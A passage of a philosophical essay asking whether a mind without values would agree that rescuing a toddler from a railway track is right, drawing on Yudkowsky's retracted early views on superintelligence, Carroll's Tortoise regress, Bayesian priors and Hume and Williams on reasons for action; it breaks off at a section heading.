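# Would a mind empty of values agree with human morality?

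## What would it mean for a mind to be empty of values?

Moral philosophers have often imagined a judge with no stake in human affairs, which would see what is right more clearly than people do because it has no appetites, loyalties or upbringing. The idea belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Suppose a toddler has wandered onto a railway track, a train is coming, and a bystander is close enough to pull the child clear. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to leave the toddler there. Would a mind that started with no human values, but had all the facts and unlimited time to think, agree?

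The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote of the "point of view of the universe", from which one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. A century later, Thomas Nagel called his book on objectivity *The View from Nowhere*, after the standpoint a person approaches by gradually setting aside what is peculiar to his own position. Neither standpoint is empty. An observer at Sidgwick's already believes that everyone's good matters equally, which is enough reason to get the toddler off the track. Nagel was describing a human being who steps back but keeps his powers of reasoning. Bernard Williams denied that there was any such outside standpoint to reach. According to Luke Elson's *No Point of View Except Ours?*, Williams thought that importance "in the scheme of things" was a leftover from an older, enchanted picture of the world, and that human activities can matter, or fail to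 matter, only from a human point of view.

### How Yudkowsky held the hope and lost it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once wanted to build the neutral judge. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that in 1999 he thought he knew nothing about morality. Killing people was probably wrong, but he wasn't sure. For all he knew, morality required the extermination of the human species, and if it did, he believed that was what should happen. His solution was a generic superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human and with no particular morality built in, which he later called a "ghost of perfect emptiness". He reasoned that because it was superintelligent, it was bound to come up with the right answer.

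In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky describes some people who think they have already found the one moral principle that any artificial mind must accept. Others have a more modest hope that a machine left free will arrive at virtue by itself, perhaps a virtue its makers never imagined. He includes his 1996 self in this second group.

Yudkowsky's messages to an internet mailing list support this account. In *Re: purpose of AIs*, he wanted a machine that would surpass people in every field "from science to philosophy", so that it would be a better judge than they are. He also told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that certain reasoning systems would produce goals of their own, whatever goals they started with. When Bostrom answered "What?!?", Yudkowsky (1999) explained in *Re: FAQ Additions* how a system could do this even from a "blank slate".

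The argument went through expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that some goal really has value, and let U(*a*) be the value of action *a* if so. If nothing has value, every action scores zero. The difference between two actions is then

EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) = [*p* × U(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0] − [*p* × U(*b*) + (1 − *p*) × 0] = *p* × [U(*a*) − U(*b*)]

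As long as *p* is above zero, the same action is better however small *p* gets. So the machine can act as if something has value and ignore the possibility that nothing does. If it also has a general rule of thumb, such as that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it, its first task is to think about the unknown goal. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky's later account of his views in 1997, adds the dilemma he posed to critics. He argued that anyone who said a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was claiming either that doing so was right or that nothing was right, and that if nothing was right, nobody could have grounds for objecting to the project.

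The arithmetic is sound, and as Yudkowsky later noted, it works equally well if every outcome is worth 100, because any constant drops out of a comparison. But it doesn't specify U, so a machine that ignores the possibility that nothing matters still has no way to determine whether U is higher with the toddler on the track or off it. The mind was also less empty than he claimed, since its design included a method for comparing actions, a disposition to take the one that scored higher, and some heuristics about goals. Yudkowsky later concluded that his deeper mistake was about the word "should". He thought of it as a sort of pure compellingness that would bind any mind that derived it, and he assumed, without noticing, that this was what people mean by "right".

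Dan Fabulich, a reader at the time, noticed another gap. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), he objected that if value has to be objective, "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" are not the only options, because a goal can have value to one agent and to nobody else. The toddler's parents want their child alive, and they would still want this even if a philosopher proved to them that nothing has objective value.

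A thought much like Fabulich's eventually led Yudkowsky to abandon the belief. *That Tiny Note of Discord* dates the change to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people would prefer a machine not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He was thinking of Brian Atkins, who was then funding his institute. His theory offered a quick answer (if nothing is right, then respecting Atkins's wishes isn't right either), but he was a perfectionist about the theory and kept going. He asked what fallback morality one would write into a superintelligence, and how, if pure logic gave it no motives. For the first time, he had to think about the machine's values as something an engineer would have to specify.

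In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky takes up a question he had previously avoided, which is where a superintelligence would get its procedure for discovering morality. If its makers have none to give, it might find one itself, but then it needs a procedure for finding procedures, and so on back to the state it was in when it was switched on. Yudkowsky cites Marcello Herreshoff's remark that people bother to run a program only when they don't know its output but do know some important fact about that output. Someone who knows no facts about morality has no grounds for expecting one program rather than another to output it. Yudkowsky also cites the "no free lunch" theorems of computer science, which state that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A reader replied that the theorem as he states it doesn't apply, since the universe is not maximally random. That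 seems a fair complaint, but the argument doesn't need the theorem, because thinking about morality means running some particular computation, and a mind needs some reason to trust that computation over a Ouija board.

Yudkowsky also knew more about morality in his sceptical years than he supposed. *The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a button that pulls a string, which flips a switch, which stops a train before it reaches a child. He could imagine then that the child's life was worth nothing, but he never thought to imagine that one should save the child and should pull the string, but should not press the button. He was also sure that "Do whatever Emperor Ming says" (Ming is the tyrant in the Flash Gordon comics) was not the whole of morality, which would be strange if he had no moral knowledge.

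Yudkowsky concluded from this, drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson, that somebody who knew nothing about right and wrong would not be talking about right and wrong at all. Similarly, somebody who thinks that beavers are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers, true or false. Kip Werking, in a reply to *Could Anything Be Right?*, thought it quite possible that the content of morality could be wholly unknown, at least for a while. He may be right about the content, but it is harder to see how somebody could start searching for it with no idea what would count as finding it, as the ghost would have to. Yudkowsky concluded only that the ghost need not agree with people about the toddler, because it might respond to different arguments or be working out the answer to a different question about what to do.

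### Four minds that could pass for empty

At least four different kinds of mind could be described as empty of values. One has no beliefs and no rules for inferring one belief from another. It is much like a rock, so we shouldn't expect it to agree with us about morality or anything else.

A more interesting candidate is a mind that reasons perfectly but has no final values. A final value is something a mind pursues for its own sake. In the chain of button, string and switch, the child's survival is the final value, and everything before it has only instrumental value, which means it matters only as a means to that end. Without the final value, the means have no point either. The perfect reasoner could work out where the train will be in ten seconds and that a tug on the toddler's arm would prevent a death, but it would have no goal that this knowledge could serve.

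A reply to *Could Anything Be Right?* describes a similar mind, a "morally empty philosopher" who considers Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two from a being that has predicted the choice. This philosopher can say which option suits an agent who wants money, without wanting money or anything else itself. The commenter adds that it should improve its own thinking, to be ready if it ever finds something to want. But that advice already assumes an aim. Unless reason alone can supply a value, as followers of Kant believe, a mind with no final values has no more cause to keep thinking than to stop.

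Another kind of mind wants only to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this wanting to do what is right *de dicto*, and contrast it with wanting particular things that happen to be right, such as the toddler's safety. The "blank slate" of 1999 was a design for such a mind, since the machine was to pursue a goal of unknown content simply because the goal had value. Its designer came close to having such a mind himself. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) says that he wants "To serve the ultimate good", and then that he hopes this will turn out to be endless growth for every human being. A mind that wanted only to do what is right would have no such hopes. It would have no inclination either way about rescuing the toddler from the track until it had found out whether doing so was right.

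Finally, a mind may lack human values because it has other values instead. Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters, for example, are imaginary creatures who care only about heaps with a prime number of pebbles. A Pebblesorter would pull the toddler off the track only if that led to more correct heaps.

Each of these minds needs its own answer, and much confusion comes from proving something about one and then claiming it about another. No argument can persuade a rock, but that does not show that a perfect reasoner would be indifferent to the toddler. Even if the Pebblesorters go on sorting pebbles forever, a mind intent on doing right might still discover what right is.

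### What "agree" can mean

"Agree" is ambiguous too. A mind might only predict that people will call it wrong to leave the toddler there, as an anthropologist can predict what people will say about a taboo she does not share. It might itself believe that leaving the child is wrong. Or that judgment might give it some motive to fetch the child.

Whether a mind without values could accept a moral claim depends partly on whether there are moral truths to accept. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. On their view, a mind that saw nothing wrong in leaving the toddler would be mistaken, just as it would be if it misjudged the speed of the train.

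Anti-realists deny that such independent moral truths exist. Some of them, called error theorists, think that moral claims are meant to describe such truths but are all false, so strictly speaking it is not wrong to leave the child. Others think that moral claims can be true, but that their truth depends on the attitudes of some person or group. Realists find both positions hard to believe. *Debate: Morality is Objective*, a forum post by a realist, describes someone who wants to eat a car, although doing so will be painful and bring no enjoyment. The realist thinks that this person surely has a reason not to eat the car, and that the reason cannot come from what the person wants. The case is less decisive than it looks, because anyone who minds pain already has a desire that counts against eating the car.

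Philosophers also disagree about whether making a moral judgment entails being motivated by it. Motivational internalists say that anyone who sincerely judges an act right has some motive to do it, though other motives may outweigh that one. If a mind declared that it ought to rescue the toddler but had no motive to do so, internalists would doubt that it had really made the judgment. Externalists say that a mind can make the judgment without being motivated. (The "internalism" that Elson discusses in connection with Williams is a different doctrine, which ties the reasons a person has to her desires.) In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Justin Clarke-Doane (2026) makes a related argument against realists. He argues that even if there are mind-independent truths about what people ought to do, and people know many of them, knowing what one ought to do does not settle what to do.

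With four minds and three senses of agreement, there are twelve things to ask about the toddler, and they are not equally hard.

| The mind | Predicts that humans will call it wrong to leave the toddler? | Accepts that it is wrong? | Is moved to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no contents and no rules of inference | No | No | No |
| Reasons perfectly, has no final values | Yes, given enough facts about people | If there is a moral truth that reasoning alone can reach | If the judgment brings its own motive |
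| Wants only to do what is right | Yes, given enough facts about people | If there is a moral truth that reasoning alone can reach | Yes, once it accepts the verdict |
| Has alien final values | Yes, given enough facts about people | Disputed, and it may not mean the same thing by "wrong" | If the judgment brings its own motive, or if a rescue serves its other ends |

People easily conflate the last two columns, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky did in their 1999 exchange. Bostrom proposed giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value and leaving them free to think. He argued that if there is an objective morality, they should discover it and change their fundamental values accordingly, so nobody who believes in one has grounds to object. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with that outcome, although he worried that conflicts between the machine's original values and the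 ones it worked out later might drive it insane. Neither man questioned the assumption that a machine that discovered an objective morality would adopt it, but a machine could accept all of that morality as true and still keep its earlier values.

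## Can any argument persuade a mind that starts with nothing?

A machine that accepts a moral claim but doesn't act on it is like a reasoner who accepts some premises but doesn't draw the conclusion that follows from them. *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Lewis Carroll's comic dialogue from 1895, is about the logical case and doesn't discuss morality. But if argument can't give a mind the habit of drawing conclusions, we shouldn't expect it to make a mind care about other people.

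### The Tortoise's notebook

Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise, although Zeno had a famous proof that he never could, and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise offers him another racecourse, one that most people think they can finish in two or three steps but that really goes on forever. It has him write down a piece of Euclid's first proof, in which two sides of a triangle each turn out to be the same length as the third:

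(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

Readers of Euclid will grant that Z follows from A and B, but the Tortoise points out that a reader could resist Z in two ways. He might agree that Z follows but doubt that A and B are true, which is an ordinary disagreement about the premises. Or he might accept A and B but deny that Z follows. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second kind of reader and force it, by logic, to accept Z.

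Achilles does what most people would do, and asks the Tortoise to accept the missing link:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles assumes that he has won, because anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. "And why must I?" asks the Tortoise. Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise remarks that this is another "if" statement, and that somebody could fail to see its truth too. So Achilles writes it down as well:

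(D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles says that logic leaves it no choice. The Tortoise replies that this claim is worth writing down too, and it becomes E. When the narrator passes by some months later, the notebook is nearly full. They have reached step 1,001, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

Achilles fails because he only ever gets the Tortoise to accept another statement, and accepting statements is different from inferring something from them. Even after the Tortoise accepts C, it still has to infer Z from A, B and C. A reader who makes inferences doesn't need C, since A and B were enough, and a reader who doesn't make them can't use C, because combining it with A and B to reach Z is itself an inference. Logicians call this inference *modus ponens*: from "X" and "if X then Y", conclude "Y". The same problem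 applies to D and every later addition.

The Tortoise is plainly an excellent reasoner that refuses to take one particular step. It follows everything Achilles says, notices what he has conceded and works out what he will have to concede next. A creature that really lacked *modus ponens* could not have done this.

Philosophers still disagree about what the dialogue proves. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that more than 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted resolution, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, their introduction to a collection of essays about it. John Woods, a contributor, thinks that Carroll had the right instinct but lacked the skill in logic to establish his point. The philosopher Peter Winch offers a reading that is enough for the question of the empty mind. Quoted in Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, he took the lesson to be that learning to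 infer "is learning to do something", and that no set of explicit rules can sum up such an activity.

### From belief to action

In *Created Already in Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky applies Carroll's lesson to machines. He says the Tortoise lacks a *dynamic*, which is something a mind does rather than a statement it stores. A mind with this dynamic adds Y to its beliefs whenever it believes X and "if X then Y". He says nobody can write a dynamic on paper, because the paper will just lie there. Even a perfect description of the dynamic is one more sentence, which the Tortoise could accept and still not conclude Y.

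He then takes the regress from belief to action. He invents a word, "fuzzle", which keeps out whatever feelings a reader has about "right" and "good". Suppose that a mind believes two things:

(A) If a toddler is on the railway track, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle.

(B) A toddler is on the railway track.

This mind does have *modus ponens*, so it concludes that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. But the toddler stays where it is unless the mind also has a dynamic that sends any action it believes is fuzzle to the system that moves its arms.

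Someone might try to supply the further dynamic by persuading the mind that acting on beliefs about what is fuzzle is itself fuzzle. But this would only give the mind another belief about what is fuzzle, and it doesn't act on those. Someone might also prove to it that minds that do fuzzle things are more fuzzle than minds that don't. The mind could accept the proof, but its behaviour would change only if it already had the habit of rewriting its own program whenever it believed that another program would be more fuzzle. Both arguments could work only on a mind that was already disposed to act on the word in some way, so neither could create the first such disposition.

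The Tortoise's regress doesn't arise for a dynamic, because a dynamic is a process, not an instruction. The regress starts only when somebody replaces the process with a sentence about it. The mind doesn't need a rule for running the dynamic, or a second rule for following the first, just as the metal strip in an old thermostat bends when the room warms up without a second strip to make it bend.

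A better objection is that "fuzzle" is not really a moral word. Yudkowsky uses it for whatever the mind is going to do, which could be scratching its nose. This limits what the example can show about morality. A motivational internalist could accept every step of the example and add that, without a link to action, the belief that rescuing the toddler is fuzzle was never a moral judgment. An externalist would say that it was a moral judgment but didn't move the mind to act. On both views, something has to connect the judgment to action, and adding more judgments doesn't do that.

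### What is left when everything is gone

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that many philosophers want a chain of justifications that someone could explain, from scratch, to an "ideal philosophy student of perfect emptiness". The student would have no assumptions to bias it, so it would accept a conclusion only because the argument was good.

As Carroll's dialogue shows, a student with no rules of inference would not accept any argument, however good. A mind with no prior expectations would not learn from observation either, because it would have no view about what any observation is evidence for. Yudkowsky concludes in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that if you could remove every assumption from a mind, you would have a rock.

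Yudkowsky thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a reasonable little ghost inside the machine, which reads the program and could hand it back if it found the program foolish. He mentions a student programmer who said, "I get the feeling that the computer just skips over all the comments." Comments are notes that programmers leave for one another, and they don't affect what the program does, but the student had half expected the computer to read them as a colleague would. Yudkowsky replies that nobody gives the code to the machine, because the code is the machine. He allows that a programmer could build a machine that reviews its own code and even returns it for correction. But more code would do the reviewing, and its standards would come from whatever the programmer had put there.

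Yudkowsky argues that even if nobody can step outside their own assumptions, people can use some of them to find out that others are wrong. People who lose their religion, for example, notice while they still believe that their prayers go unanswered, or that the God who consoles them never tells them the hundredth digit of pi. They don't empty their minds before assessing their faith. Yudkowsky admits that his own reasoning is ultimately circular, since he trusts the past as a guide to the future partly because doing so has worked before. But he thinks examining an assumption with the only mind one has is different from refusing to examine it.

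Examining one's own reasoning works better for some minds than for others. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks them why they stick to a rule that has always failed, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" By their own standards this is an excellent reason, and they could keep examining themselves and grow more confident each time. Yudkowsky has no argument that would persuade them, and doesn't claim to. He does point out that natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that worked like this, which gives people a reason to trust their own brains a little more. But only someone who already learns from experience could appreciate that reason.

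The example of the rock is a good reply to anyone who wanted a judge with no assumptions. We learn much less from it about the perfect reasoner without final values, because that reasoner still has its logic and its knowledge of trains.

### Every possible mind

Yudkowsky also claims that no argument is compelling to every possible mind, including minds that don't start empty. An argument is compelling to a mind, in this sense, if it changes what that mind believes or does, whether or not the argument is valid.

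He begins by counting the minds that someone could describe completely in a trillion bits or fewer (a bit is a single 0 or 1). There are at least 2 to the power of a trillion such descriptions, a number about 300 billion digits long. Each one is a chance for "all minds do X" to be false and for "at least one mind does X" to be true. So whatever argument you choose, it seems that some mind must reject it.

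The number of minds is impressive only if we assume that each one accepts or rejects the argument independently of the others. If each mind had a probability *p* of rejecting it, the probability that all *N* minds would accept it would then be (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is practically zero for an *N* this large, even if *p* is one in a billion. But we have no grounds for assuming independence, because a single fact can make a statement true of all the minds. Every mind in this class has a description of a trillion bits or fewer, because that is how Yudkowsky picked the class. A less trivial example is that none of these minds will ever find the largest prime number, since there isn't one. Having more minds makes an exception more likely only if an exception is possible, and somebody who believes in a universally compelling moral argument denies that it is. Yudkowsky may have noticed this weakness,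 as he writes only that the count "would seem to argue" for his conclusion.

Yudkowsky's better reason is that for any mind that accepts an argument, one could build a second that does not. In the first mind, accepting the argument corresponds to some physical event, such as a transistor's output going to +3 volts at a certain moment. The second machine is identical except for a tiny trapdoor under the transistor. At that moment, a little gray man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the machine does not accept the argument. This breaks no law of physics, because the machine's engineers built the man in. To insist that the argument must convince the second machine too, Yudkowsky says, you would have to imagine a little blue woman whom nobody built appearing out of nowhere to strangle the little gray man.

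The same method works for any argument. A second machine runs the original mind until it is about to say yes, then says no. The part added to the original mind needs only a short description, and it needn't understand the argument, since a timer would do. If the second machine counts as a mind, this proves that a dissenting mind exists, which the counting argument did not prove.

One reader who commented on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* imagined a copy of himself running on a computer with a voice recognition device attached. Whenever the device hears someone ask whether the sky is blue, it resets the copy to the state it was once in after hearing someone ask whether the sky is green. The reader said he would call the copy a mind and the device something external to it. The gray man looks much like the device. He tampers with the output without finding a flaw in the argument or even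 considering it. If the mind is everything except the trapdoor, then the argument did convince it.

This seems right about the gray man, but he is only the crudest way to build a mind that rejects an argument. An engineer could build the disagreement into the whole machine by giving it different rules of inference or different expectations about the world, and then there would be no separate device to remove. The two observers of the barrel, described below, disagree in this way.

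### Who ever expected to persuade every mind?

Another reader of the essay was puzzled that Yudkowsky thought he had an opponent. The reader said that only a straw man would doubt that irrational minds are possible, since we meet them every day, and that people actually believe some arguments would convince any *sufficiently rational* mind. Someone else replied that hardly anybody claims their arguments should convince everyone, but that most people present them as if they should.

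The first of these readers is right that the result is easy. If "compelling" means "does in fact persuade", and "mind" includes any physical system that can take in an argument, a paragraph is enough to describe a mind that would not be persuaded. Still, the result rules out the hope Yudkowsky once had, that a machine would arrive at the right values however its makers had built it. It also shows that facts can't be separated from opinions by whether every possible mind could come to agree with them. Some people feel that "the sky is blue" must be an arbitrary personal opinion if even one possible mind could never accept it, but no claim passes that test.

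The result cannot refute moral realism by itself because, as Chris Hallquist pointed out in 2013, it applies to mathematics and science as much as to morality. The gray man can flip the transistor for "7 + 5 = 12" as easily as the one for "it is wrong to leave the toddler there", and an engineer could build a machine that would never conclude from fossils that the earth is old. Nobody infers from this that 7 + 5 has no correct answer or that the earth has no age. Anyone who infers from the same construction that there are no moral truths needs a further premise to explain why the lack of a universally persuasive argument rules out truths in ethics but not in arithmetic.

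Hallquist's comparison removes one objection to moral realism, but it doesn't make moral claims resemble arithmetic in any other way, and the two dissenters illustrate at least one difference. A machine that believes 7 + 5 is 11 will run into trouble whatever it wants. If it leaves room for eleven crates on a truck, then tries to load seven and then five more, one won't fit. But a machine that rejects every argument for rescuing the toddler may succeed at everything it tries to do. A realist can reply that the second machine is also mistaken but doesn't suffer for it. This reply is coherent, but the realist then has to explain how the machine could ever discover its mistake.

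A more modest claim is that all *rational* minds would agree. The gray man doesn't refute this claim, because a defender can say that a machine with a saboteur under its transistor is not rational. Yudkowsky doesn't object to restricting the claim to a smaller group of minds, and he allows that there may be arguments that would persuade every human being with an intact brain. But it matters how the defender picks the group. If a mind counts as rational only when it agrees that someone should rescue the toddler, then all rational minds agree about the toddler, but a Pebblesorter could prove in the same way that all rational minds love prime numbers. The claim becomes interesting when "rational" is defined independently of the toddler, for example as drawing valid inferences, avoiding contradictions and learning from experience. Its defenders then have to show that a mind indifferent to the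 toddler must fail at one of these, and the trapdoor story doesn't prove that they can't.

Phil Goetz, who also commented on the essay, wanted to restrict "mind" differently, to mean a program that controls an agent with goals in the real world. He complained that Yudkowsky was using the word to mean something like any function a computer can calculate. Goetz thought that if such agents also had to look after themselves and compete with others like them for resources, sufficiently intelligent artificial minds might vary less than human minds do. That may be true, but it is a conjecture about what survives. Goetz did not say which values would be left, and competition for resources does not obviously favour minds that would stop for a toddler.

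### Two observers and a barrel

Yudkowsky gives another example of disagreement, this time without a saboteur. Two minds watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Both follow Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. One gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red, and the other gives it 2/7. They differ because they started with different *priors*, the probabilities a mind assigns before seeing the evidence.

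The arithmetic is simple if we describe the priors with what statisticians call Beta distributions. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works as though the mind had already seen *a* red balls and *b* white ones in its imagination. After *n* real draws, of which *r* were red,

probability that the next ball is red = (*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The first mind has a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every possible proportion of red balls as equally likely. Its answer is (1 + 4) / (2 + 5) = 5/7. Yudkowsky doesn't specify the second mind's prior, but one that fits is Beta(1, 11.5), since (1 + 4) / (12.5 + 5) = 5/17.5 = 2/7. A mind with this prior started out expecting only 8% of the balls to be red. Five draws raised its estimate to 2/7, which is still well below the first mind's 5/7.

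Suppose the draws continue, with four in every five balls coming out red. (The Beta(1, 11.5) prior and this longer run are illustrations added here, not taken from Yudkowsky's essay.) The last column of the table adds a third mind, which is certain from the start that each ball has a 2/7 chance of being red, regardless of the others.

| Draws so far | Red balls | Beta(1, 1) prior | Beta(1, 11.5) prior | Certain of 2/7 |
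|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.794 | 0.720 | 0.286 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.799 | 0.791 | 0.286 |

After a thousand draws, the first two minds' estimates differ by less than one percentage point. Neither mind has persuaded the other or given up its prior. Their estimates are close because a thousand real balls far outweigh twelve and a half imaginary ones. The third mind follows Bayes's rule just as faithfully, but its estimate has not changed at all, and it regards the 800 red balls as an astonishing run of luck.

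Shared observations can push two minds in opposite directions before settling their disagreement. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky imagines that three of the first nine balls drawn from an urn are red and six are white. A mind that began by thinking every proportion of red balls equally likely gives the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. Another mind thinks that the urn started with ten balls of each colour and that nobody puts any back. Seven of the remaining eleven balls would then be red, so it gives a 7/11 chance. Each white ball makes the first mind expect more white balls and the second expect more red ones. But an eleventh white ball would show that the second mind was wrong about the urn.

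In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins worked out when two observers with different priors, watching the same endless stream of data, are guaranteed to agree. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, the condition is absolute continuity, which requires that whenever one observer gives an event a probability of zero, the other does too. If this holds in both directions, each observer, judging by its own prior, can be certain that their forecasts will merge. That is, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event will shrink to zero. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, puts the theorem less formally, saying that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree if they have enough data in common.

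The first two observers of the barrel satisfy the condition, because both leave open every proportion of red balls between none and all. The third doesn't, because it has ruled out every long-run proportion except 2/7, and the other two each give zero probability to the proportion being exactly 2/7. The theorem also sets no limit on how long agreement will take. And it guarantees agreement only according to the observers' own priors, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the truth is something both of them have ruled out.

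Observations can bring very different minds to agree about the world, even though no argument could have forced them to agree and neither had to start from nothing. The balls could settle the disagreement because the two minds expected different things to come out of the barrel. But suppose a human and a Pebblesorter have different final values and exactly the same beliefs about trains, toddlers and pebbles. They assign the same probability to everything they might observe, so however long they watch, no observation will be evidence for the human's values over the Pebblesorter's.

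Expected utility makes the same point, once the formula is written out over every possible outcome *o* of an action *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Evidence changes P, the probabilities, through Bayes's rule, which contains no instruction for changing U, the values. With unlimited evidence, the human and the Pebblesorter would agree on which heaps of pebbles are prime and on when, to the second, the train will reach the toddler, but only the human would run to the track.

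Experience changes what people care about. A man who was never interested in children may find, after holding his newborn daughter, that her welfare matters to him more than anything else. But the experience has this effect because of what human beings are like, and a Pebblesorter who held the baby might not come to care about her. In Yudkowsky's terms, the man already had a dynamic that turns such an experience into a new final value.

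A mind that wants to do what is right, whatever that may be, seems more promising. For this mind, "rescuing the toddler is right" is a belief that evidence could in principle make more or less probable. But the mind also needs a view about what it should expect to observe if rescuing the toddler is right and what it should expect if it isn't. Suppose one such mind treats a child's screams as evidence that something wrong is happening, and another treats a heap of eight pebbles as evidence of the same thing. They can agree about every scream and every pebble, and hearing more screams will not help them work out which of them is reading the evidence correctly. Many realists would say that moral intuitions provide the missing data for ethics, as perception does for science. A mind without human values would then need to have such intuitions itself, or a reason to trust human ones.

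## Can reason alone supply a mind with values?

Bayes's rule can't supply a mind with values, but reason may include more than Bayes's rule. Suppose a mind reasons perfectly, has no final values, and knows that a toddler is on a train track and when the train will arrive. Followers of Kant think that merely by asking itself what to do, such a mind commits itself to caring about other people. David Hume thought that no amount of reasoning would make it care about anything.

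### Why the man hates pain

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful. If you ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Hume didn't think the man needed one, since every chain of means has to end in something valued for its own sake.

Hume had already argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason can't supply that last item. He thought reasoning only compares ideas, as in arithmetic, and works out causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he has to pay. If he didn't care, the total would be just a number to him. Likewise, knowing how to save the toddler doesn't move the perfect reasoner to do it.

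Hume also argued that a desire can't be mistaken in the way a belief can. A belief is about how things are, so it can be false. Hume says that being angry is simply a condition he is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, and no fact can contradict a condition. He allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief. Otherwise, he thought, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. The perfect reasoner would not have even that preference, because it depends on caring about one's finger.

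Thomas Nagel replied in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that even if every action has a desire behind it, the desire need not have come first. A woman of thirty who realises that she will be poor at seventy may start wanting to save because she has seen a reason to. Christine Korsgaard, a leading modern Kantian, argued in 1986 that Hume assumes what he needs to prove. On his account, reasoning can't move anyone to act because all it does is compare ideas and trace causes. If there were also a principle of reason about what to pursue, a rational mind would follow it, just as it follows *modus ponens*. This seems right, but Kantians still have to produce such a principle.

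### Owen Wingrave's reasons

Bernard Williams turned Hume's thought into a claim about reasons for action. His essay "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) borrows a character from Henry James, Owen Wingrave, whose family wants him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen has no wish to join and hates everything about military life, but his family insists that he has a reason to enlist.

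Williams thought Owen's family couldn't be right that he has a reason to enlist regardless of what he wants. People sometimes act for the reasons they have, so a reason must be something that could explain what a person did. The family's claim could explain Owen's enlisting only if he came to believe it and the belief moved him. He would also have to reach that belief by thinking correctly, since his family could talk him into it even if it were false. But thinking about what to do has to start from something he already cares about, and nothing Owen cares about would lead him to enlist.

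Williams concluded that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her existing motives. He defined both motives and deliberation broadly. Motives include loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response. Deliberation includes correcting false beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a bottle he thinks contains gin if it is actually petrol. It also includes working out what would make an evening entertaining, and imagining an outcome vividly enough to start or stop wanting it.

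On Williams's view, the perfect reasoner has no reason to pull the toddler off the track. It has no false beliefs to correct, and because it has no motives, even vividly imagining the toddler's death would not move it to act. It also has no reason to leave the toddler there, or to do anything else.

Elson calls the plain version of this view austere internalism. It holds that an agent has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would promote one of her desires, perhaps after some correction to how she formed them. He contrasts it with a moderate version, which he attributes to Mark Schroeder and Julia Markovits. They agree that all reasons depend on desires, but try to use the correction to show that everybody has certain reasons, normally the moral ones. Even if they succeed, a mind must already want something for the correction to apply.

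John McDowell suggested in 1995 that Owen might come to see a reason to enlist through something other than deliberation, perhaps a conversion, and that he could have had this reason all along. This is a good answer to Williams, but McDowell thereby grants that someone could reason faultlessly and never see the reason. Kantians could instead start from Williams's own claim that any rational deliberator has an interest in being correctly informed. If a perfect reasoner must have that interest, it isn't quite empty of values and has some reason to watch the track, but an accurate record of the accident would satisfy that interest as well as a rescue would.

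Perhaps a rational mind must at least want to do whatever it has reason to do. On Williams's view, what a mind has reason to do depends on what it wants, so if this is its only desire, it has no reason to do anything in particular.

If there are reasons that don't depend on desires, a mind without values has something to look for, but it can't see those reasons directly. Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, calls such an agent a normative fetishist. She can't see her wife's drowning as a reason to jump in. She has to infer it from a principle, as a person who couldn't see that one line was longer than another would have to measure them. Buss adds that she can't feel the force of the principle either. She can only believe that some person, group or text has declared it to be a sound guide, so she resembles somebody who obeys an order without knowing why it makes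 sense. The perfect reasoner, with no such authority to rely on, would have to find the principle by reasoning.

### Consistent indifference

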